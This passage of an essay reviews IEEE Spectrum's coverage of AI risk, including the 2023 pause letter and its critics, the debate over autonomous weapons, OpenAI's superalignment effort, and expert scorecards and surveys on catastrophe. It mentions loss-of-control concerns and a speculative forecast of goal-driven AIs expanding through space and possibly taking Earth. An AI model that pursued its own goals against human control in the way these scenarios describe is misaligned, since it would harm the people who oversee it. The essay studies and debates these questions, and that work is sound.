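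The interviews do raise a different problem with Anderson's approach, because a signer's stated reason can hide what the signer thinks is causing the trouble. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made Russell's point about incomplete objectives to the students and added that people can't know beforehand where optimizing them will lead. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics who signed to get regulators moving, called the deployment of poorly understood systems "just bad engineering", which is nearly Russell's phrase. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, was worried about fraudsters cloning voices, but also about AI helping someone produce toxic agents that could kill large numbers of people. He saw a possible future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right".

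A reporter could accurately classify all three under misuse or missing regulation, but none of them would fit comfortably among people who consider the larger danger a distraction.

The signers' reasons are also weak evidence of whether the letter was right. The institute's staff wrote it, and they conceded in their FAQs that not all signers agreed with them "a hundred percent". Even if most signers had other worries, the letter's argument about control could still be correct. To judge that argument, Anderson would have needed to put it to someone who believed it and someone who didn't, as Spectrum had done with Russell and Brooks, four years apart.

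### Gebru's objection

Gebru was an obvious person to quote because Google had fired her in December 2020 amid a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Spectrum covered in spring 2022 in Eliza Strickland's *Timnit Gebru Is Building a Slow AI Movement*. UMBC, a Maryland university, posted an extract under the same title (2022), in which Gebru's colleague Alex Hanna complains that a lot of AI research serves only AI itself. She says researchers have "this big hammer" and everything looks to them like a nail.

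When the pause letter appeared, WRAL TechWire's *Will nonhuman minds replace us* (2023) presented Slow AI as an earlier part of the same pushback. Slow AI has less in common with the letter than its name suggests. Hanna wanted technology that works for people, and said in 2022 that she wasn't necessarily thinking of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe. The pause letter is an almost pure case of that principle, since its signers want developers to hold back powerful systems until they are confident that the effects will be good.

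Gebru objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds while companies were already hurting people with existing systems. She also objected to its use of her paper on language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The letter lists the paper first in its references, among research meant to show that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. But the paper is about the environmental costs and biases of language models, and it doesn't credit them with anything like human intelligence. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development is* repeated a report in *The Guardian* that researchers cited in the letter had harshly criticized it.

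The institute replied that it also cared about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". That is true, but public attention is limited, and a letter with one headline demand will mostly get attention for that demand. Gebru's complaint is strongest on this point. It is weaker against the letter's actual requests, because auditing, liability and watermarks would help against the harms she describes whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

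Anderson's contrast between "sensationalism" and the real problems also assumed that loss of control was not a real problem, which was the point in dispute, though the word is a fair enough description of the letter's rhetoric. Zorpette had made a similar assumption in 2008, but in an opinion essay. Anderson's sentence appeared in a news report, where readers have less warning that they are getting the writer's opinion.

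### The comparison with killer robots

Anderson drew a parallel with the campaign against "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without a person making the decision. In both cases, the Future of Life Institute organized an open letter, and AI researchers asked for a halt to something that powerful organizations wanted to build. Anderson wrongly dated the first killer robots letter to 2016. Walsh (2015), who helped publish it, gives the date as 28 July 2015 in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*.

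Spectrum's history with this campaign goes back even further, to late 2012, when its robotics editor, Evan Ackerman, argued against a ban soon after Human Rights Watch had called for one. "We're unashamedly pro-robot around here," he wrote. His case, in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots, But You Shouldn't*, has three main steps. Robots have no motives and only execute what people program, so any danger comes from the people. A robot with infrared, radar and high-resolution cameras should soon be better than a soldier at telling a rifle from an ice cream cone, and when it can't tell, its programmers can have it hold fire. And after one robot makes a mistake, programmers can correct every robot at once.

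The first of these steps is outdated because it describes machines that follow rules someone wrote down. Developers now train AI systems on data and often can't explain what the systems do. Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, one of the researchers who had studied GPT-4 most closely, whether the model had developed its own internal goals. Struckman and Kupiec quote Bubeck's answer: "We have no idea."

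Ackerman returned to the subject on 30 July 2015, two days after the open letter, in *We should not ban 'Killer Robots,' and here's why*. The subtitle gives his main reason, that "we're not going to be able to prevent them from existing". Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes the article at length, including a comparison with self-driving cars. Ackerman argues that a car that is 5 percent more likely than you to keep you safe is worth having even though it will sometimes crash. If armed robots could reduce casualties in the same way, he asks, "aren't we then ethically obligated to develop them?"

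The Gizmodo writer, who had signed the letter, replied that the proposed ban covered only offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, while Ackerman had considered only robots that stayed within their programming. Russell and colleagues answered Ackerman in Spectrum. The roboticist Ron Arkin took a middle position. In *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015), he is "not averse to a ban" but wants research to continue because the machines might harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

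The best answer to the comparison with cars came in *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 guest post for IEEE Spectrum by Mark Gubrud, a physicist who had worked on arms control since the 1980s. Gubrud grants that an autonomous weapon could sometimes do less harm than a dumber one, but he worries about how opposing armies' weapons will interact. Hostile teams design their systems in secret, so nobody can test how two networks of weapons will behave when they meet. The networks might start a war by accident and then escalate it faster than people can follow. Gubrud traces his view to 1988, when a US Navy air defense system mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner while the system's operators were relying on complicated automation under time pressure.

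A car's safety record doesn't measure this kind of risk. If robots killed 5 percent fewer civilians in each war but made wars 6 percent more common, more civilians would die.

Gubrud, IEEE Spectrum's guest author, also corrected a claim by the magazine's own editor, Ackerman, who had written that new Pentagon directives meant military robots would "never, ever, ever" operate without a human in the loop. Gubrud correctly pointed out that the policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not define, and that it lets officials approve weapons that select and kill people on their own. The correction matters a great deal because Ackerman had offered the directives as reassurance.

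The last round began in November 2017 with *Slaughterbots*, a short film by supporters of a ban. In the film, terrorists massacre people with tiny explosive drones. The defense analyst Paul Scharre, whom Gubrud names as an architect of the Pentagon policy, attacked it in Spectrum a month later. His think tank, CNAS, reprints the opening of his article in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), which calls the film great propaganda, a miserable failure as an argument, and "very much science fiction". Russell replied with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Scharre closed the exchange in February 2018, thanking them for a "thorough, point-by-point reply" in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018).

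A staff editor argued one side of the debate, and the magazine published outside writers on both. The contributors also answered one another, which rarely happened in the 2008 special report.

The pause letter faced one of the same objections as the proposed ban on autonomous weapons, that a halt is pointless because somebody will go ahead regardless. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive who signed the letter, doubted that companies chasing AGI would let a group of researchers get in the way if they saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver it. But the objection is stronger against a ban on weapons. Every major military power was interested in autonomous weapons by 2016, and commercial markets supplied much of the technology. In early 2023 only a handful of companies, few enough to meet in one room, could train a model bigger than GPT-4. They distrusted one another, but the Future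 of Life Institute was asking them to pause for six months, which it thought too short for anyone else to catch up.

### From the extinction statement to 2026

Spectrum does not seem to have published a separate news report on the extinction statement, but mentioned it in one sentence of a June 2023 scorecard of expert opinion. The magazine's other prominent item on the dangers of AI that spring was the interview in which Brooks told everyone to calm down.

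Leaving out the extinction statement is a bigger omission than it looks. Anderson reported the pause letter by asking engineers why they had signed, and found that most had something more modest in mind. The same approach would have produced a very different article about the extinction statement, because its signers had endorsed a single claim about extinction. Three of them ran the companies building the most advanced systems, so it would also have been harder to dismiss them as outsiders who didn't understand the technology. The magazine could also have run a skeptical article about why executives would warn of a danger and keep building it.

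By early September 2023, Spectrum had taken up the technical side of the question in "OpenAI's Moonshot: Solving the AI Alignment Problem", apparently an interview by Strickland with OpenAI's Jan Leike. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. *OpenAI's Moonshot* (Abulafia, 2023), an automatically generated summary, describes the article as an account of the challenges that AGI poses and of OpenAI's new approach to them. Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the company's "superalignment" team, which was meant to keep AI under human control if it surpassed human intelligence. A Spectrum reporter had contrasted talk of such machines with the real problems in April, but by September the magazine was treating their control as an engineering project.

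OpenAI had promised the project's team 20 percent of its computing power, but TIME's *Jan Leike* reports that Leike left in May 2024, complaining that his researchers had struggled to get the computing they needed and that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked Leike and said the company was committed to doing more. Leike's account supports what several signers of the pause letter had said a year earlier, that competition would push companies along even when their own staff wanted more caution.

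In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its call for a six-month pause with a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) counted more than 800 signers at the launch, including Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak as well as the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the musician will.i.am. The institute has since collected 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as its page shows for the pause letter. It also released a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64 percent wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI development, though the institute is not a neutral pollster because it campaigns for a ban.

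Axios noted that the companies had largely ignored the 2023 call for a pause. Most of the signers who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec had expected that. They wanted regulators and the public to take notice, and a survey in which three-quarters of adults favor strong regulation suggests that at least the public has.

The Future of Life Institute's emphasis has moved toward the concerns Anderson heard from IEEE members. In March 2026 it published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose summary warns of companies replacing people in more and more roles and of power collecting in "unaccountable institutions", but doesn't mention extinction.

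## Three attempts to chart expert opinion: 2008, 2017 and 2023

The June 2023 Spectrum article that mentioned the extinction statement was a scorecard of what well-known people thought about AI. The magazine had published similar round-ups in 2008 and 2017, setting people's views side by side to show how far they disagreed.

### Wallich's chart and Bostrom's complaint

The 2008 special report included a who's who of the singularity by Paul Wallich. The announcement, which Nanowerk carried as *The Singularity*, described it as a "scorecard of true believers, atheists, and agnostics". Readers could download it as a poster, according to *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter. In Wallich's color code, green meant a true believer who thinks the singularity will happen within 30 years.

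One of the green names was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind the orthogonality thesis. A blog post had called the magazine's coverage a "sad little attempt" but thought Wallich's chart was a bright spot. Bostrom commented on the post that brightness is relative, and objected that Wallich had marked him as a believer while correctly quoting him as giving "less than a 50% probability to superintelligence being developed by 2033".

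Strictly, the quotation and the label don't contradict each other, though they seem to. Thirty years from June 2008 is 2038, five years after the date in the quotation. Someone who gave 48 percent by 2033 and 53 percent by 2038 would fit both. Someone who gave 30 percent by 2033 would have to add more than 20 points over the next five years to fit the label, which is odd without a special reason to expect a breakthrough then. The quotation gives only an upper limit, so it neither rules out the label nor supports it.

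The date 2033 comes from a 1997 paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, in which Bostrom outlined a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. He estimated that human-level intelligence needs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, and that computers following Moore's Law would reach even the higher figure by 2024 at the latest. He also made "a wild guess" that researchers might understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them within about fifteen years. These estimates alone could easily give the impression that he was convinced superhuman AI would arrive by 2033.

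But in March 2008 Bostrom added a postscript explaining that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since one could also outline a case against. All things considered, he put the chance by 2033 below half. Wallich's quotation seems to come from this postscript, because the wording matches and the ellipsis falls where Bostrom had written "all-things-considered". If so, whoever compiled the entry colored him green even though they had his explanation at hand.

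A year later, Bostrom (2009) wrote in *Superintelligence* that human-level AI might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that people should give some credence to each possibility. He would clearly belong among the agnostics on a chart that had that category.

Bostrom's other complaint, made only in passing, is more serious than the one about the wrong date. Wallich wrote that Bostrom's "central argument" was that once the singularity comes near, people will kick themselves for not having brought it about sooner. Bostrom said he didn't endorse this. The error made him sound impatient for a technology whose downside, he wrote in 2009, "includes existential risk".

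The same issue had a second panel, made up of ten technology figures who gave short answers in their own words. In Ross's abridgement, *The Singularity*, five of them reject the singularity or expect it to be centuries away, three broadly accept it, and two take no clear position. Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's Law is named, was among the skeptics and admitted he didn't know why he felt that way.

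The views of Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later a company that models the human neocortex, show how little a label like "atheist" can convey. He thought the singularity would never happen, because exponential growth uses up resources and always runs into limits. Yet he also expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly, so his disbelief offers little comfort to anyone worried about losing control of such machines. The investor Eric Hahn, who wasn't worried about *The Matrix* but hoped the new intelligence wouldn't run Windows, was the only person on the panel to bring up hostile machines.

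### The 2017 questionnaire

For its June 2017 special issue, Spectrum asked a group of technologists and visionaries when computers would be as capable as the brain, how such computers would change the world, and whether the respondents had any qualms about that future. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) lists ten people, while Futurism's *Experts Weigh in on AI and the Singularity* (2017) counted nine respondents. The table covers everyone on Spectrum's list except the neuroscientist Henry Markram.

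| Respondent | When? | Qualms? |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson, economist | Within a century or so with brain emulation, two to four centuries without it | Yes, because the change is so large |
| Martine Rothblatt, founder of the transhumanist Terasem Movement | This century | None |
| Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM Watson | Not for a long time, perhaps | No answer |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | By 2029 | Sees peril as well as promise, and wants people to merge with AI |
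| Carver Mead, emeritus professor at Caltech | No answer | Says the good in technology has far outweighed the bad |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Credibly within a few decades, but very uncertain | Keeping control of AI as it becomes more intelligent |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | Well over 100 years | None |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist at New York University | 20 to 50 years for fluent reading and reasoning | Machines with too much power |
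| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher at the Swiss lab IDSIA | Soon, for raw computing power | No answer |

The headline gave a range from "right around the corner" to hundreds of years, partly because the experts were forecasting different things. Brooks replaced the magazine's question with his own, about when machines would be recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans, which is much harder than matching what the brain can do. He gave machines as intelligent and conscious as dogs 50 to 100 years. Schmidhuber was talking about cheap hardware, and Marcus about understanding text and reasoning about new situations. Kurzweil and Brooks did disagree, but the gap between their dates doesn't measure by how much. AI has already come much further in reading and reasoning than Marcus's earliest date of 2037 would suggest.

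The magazine asked most people whether they had any qualms, but it asked Bostrom for his "biggest qualms", which assumed he had some. He named the problem of scalable control, which is how to engineer an AI that keeps behaving as intended, as an extension of human will, however intelligent it becomes. He added that researchers were already working on it.

Brooks had "no qualms at all". He argued that the world will have changed so much in more than 100 years that worrying now is a parlor game, and he made clear that he meant Bostrom too. Crowder (2017) wrote "No point in qualming, indeed" on the website of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and recommended the issue's articles about rat brains.

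Here too, Brooks's calm depends on capable machines being far off. Bostrom is concerned about such machines whenever they arrive, although the concern is less urgent if Brooks is right.

Rothblatt did give a reason that doesn't depend on the date. People will choose which machines survive, she argued, and there is no more market for a bad robot than for a bad car. If somebody builds a hostile machine at home, she said, friendly machines will help catch it. But buyers can only reject faults they notice, and social media companies found a very large market for products that, according to Russell, manipulated their users. The friendly machines would also have to be at least as capable as the hostile one, which she doesn't show.

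Having qualms didn't necessarily mean fearing extinction, either. Hanson thought anyone without qualms wasn't paying attention, but he expected humans to own most of the capital in a machine-driven boom and so become collectively very rich. Marcus worried less about how clever machines would be than about how much power people would give them, pointing out that a president can do a lot of damage whatever their IQ.

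Schmidhuber gave the most dramatic forecast when asked how such machines would change the world. He expected AIs with their own goals to build self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt, transform the rest of the solar system, and then spread through the galaxy within a few million years. He thought most of them would care more about space than about people, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. This is only mildly reassuring, because AIs that take over the asteroids might also take Earth if doing so required little effort.

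### The 2023 scorecard

In 2023 the magazine went back to summarizing experts' views instead of asking for them. For *The AI Apocalypse Scorecard*, the editors "scoured news articles, social media feeds, and books" for public statements by 22 AI luminaries, then used their own judgment to mark each person yes, no or maybe. They asked anyone they had misrepresented to get in touch.

The Decoder's *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI* counted eight who believed that large language models can lead to AGI and four who believed that AGI could lead to doomsday. The other 18 were a mixture of no and maybe on doomsday, so the count doesn't show how many dismissed the risk. The editors put Yann LeCun firmly among those who reject such scenarios, so the number who took catastrophe seriously as a possibility could be anything from 4 to 21.

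The count of eight has a different problem. It concerns only one route to AGI, so a researcher who expected AGI within ten years from another kind of system would count as a no.

The editors' introduction contrasts Brooks with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about superintelligence. Yudkowsky saw GPT-4 as a clear sign that AGI was imminent, while Brooks thought AGI was no closer than it had been 30 years earlier. The editors also call Bostrom one of the earliest "doomsayers" and say that people like LeCun reject such scenarios as "sci-fi twaddle". The second phrase is presumably their paraphrase of LeCun's opinion. Even so, both phrases disparage Bostrom's side, and the editors use no similar language about LeCun.

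The editors place researchers who worry about lost jobs, bias, propaganda and deepfakes between these two camps. It is unclear whether the verdict "Worrisome? Yes, extremely so. Apocalyptic? No." is the researchers' or the editors'. The grouping also puts everyone on a single scale from doom to calm, where many people don't fit. For example, someone can think mass unemployment is likely and also see a 5 percent chance of something far worse.

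Bostrom's label changed from "true believer" in 2008 to "doomsayer" in 2023, but his published views had not changed nearly that much. In 2009 he was already calling it an open question whether superintelligence would turn out well. The editors' question had changed more. In 2008 they sorted people by whether they expected the singularity, and a believer was an enthusiast, perhaps a gullible one. By 2023 they were sorting people by whether they thought AI would wreck civilization. That question separates Kurzweil from Bostrom, whereas the older one would put them close together because both took superhuman machines seriously.

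### Why a survey gives a different answer

None of these panels can measure expert opinion. Editors choose people who are famous for holding strong views, which suits an article but makes the sample unrepresentative. Adding two more people who expected catastrophe would have raised their share from 18 to 25 percent. Researchers who had never spoken publicly about the subject could not appear on the scorecard. Even if the 22 names had been drawn at random, four yes answers would be compatible with a true share from about 7 to 39 percent.

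Recording answers as yes, no or maybe also hides how worried people are. Suppose four of the 22 thought catastrophe 60 percent likely and the other 18 thought it 5 percent likely. The editors might reasonably record four yeses and 18 noes, which would look reassuring, but the average estimate would be 15 percent, a high risk for a catastrophe.

AI Impacts, a research group, has tried to do better by polling thousands of researchers who publish at major AI conferences, regardless of their views on risk. Its *FAQ* on the method lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and in October 2025 it described the 2024 results as coming soon. The group invited about 20,000 people to take the 2023 survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Half of the respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent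 and severe disempowerment" of the species.

That result is compatible with the scorecard. Someone who gives the disaster a 5 percent chance thinks it very unlikely, and an editor would probably mark that person as a no or a maybe. By giving a probability in the survey, respondents could express a worry that wouldn't show on the scorecard.

The survey has its own selection problem. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. If many skeptics did the same, the published figures would overstate how worried the field is. But the questions about extinction don't force anyone to predict it, since a skeptic who takes part can answer zero. AI Impacts, defending its own work, says that misunderstandings have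 led people to underrate its methods, and it accepts some of the blame for describing the 2022 survey too briefly. A sample chosen by publication record is still much better evidence of what researchers believe than 22 names chosen by a magazine, but it doesn't measure how large the risk is.

Careful surveyors can also mislabel an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its standing panel of experts, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average guess was 23 percent, which the institute's report first presented as a probability. A reader objected in the comments under *Introducing LEAP* that nobody had asked the experts for a probability, and the institute corrected the wording in November 2025. The two measures differ because an expert who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of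 the panel to call it rapid.
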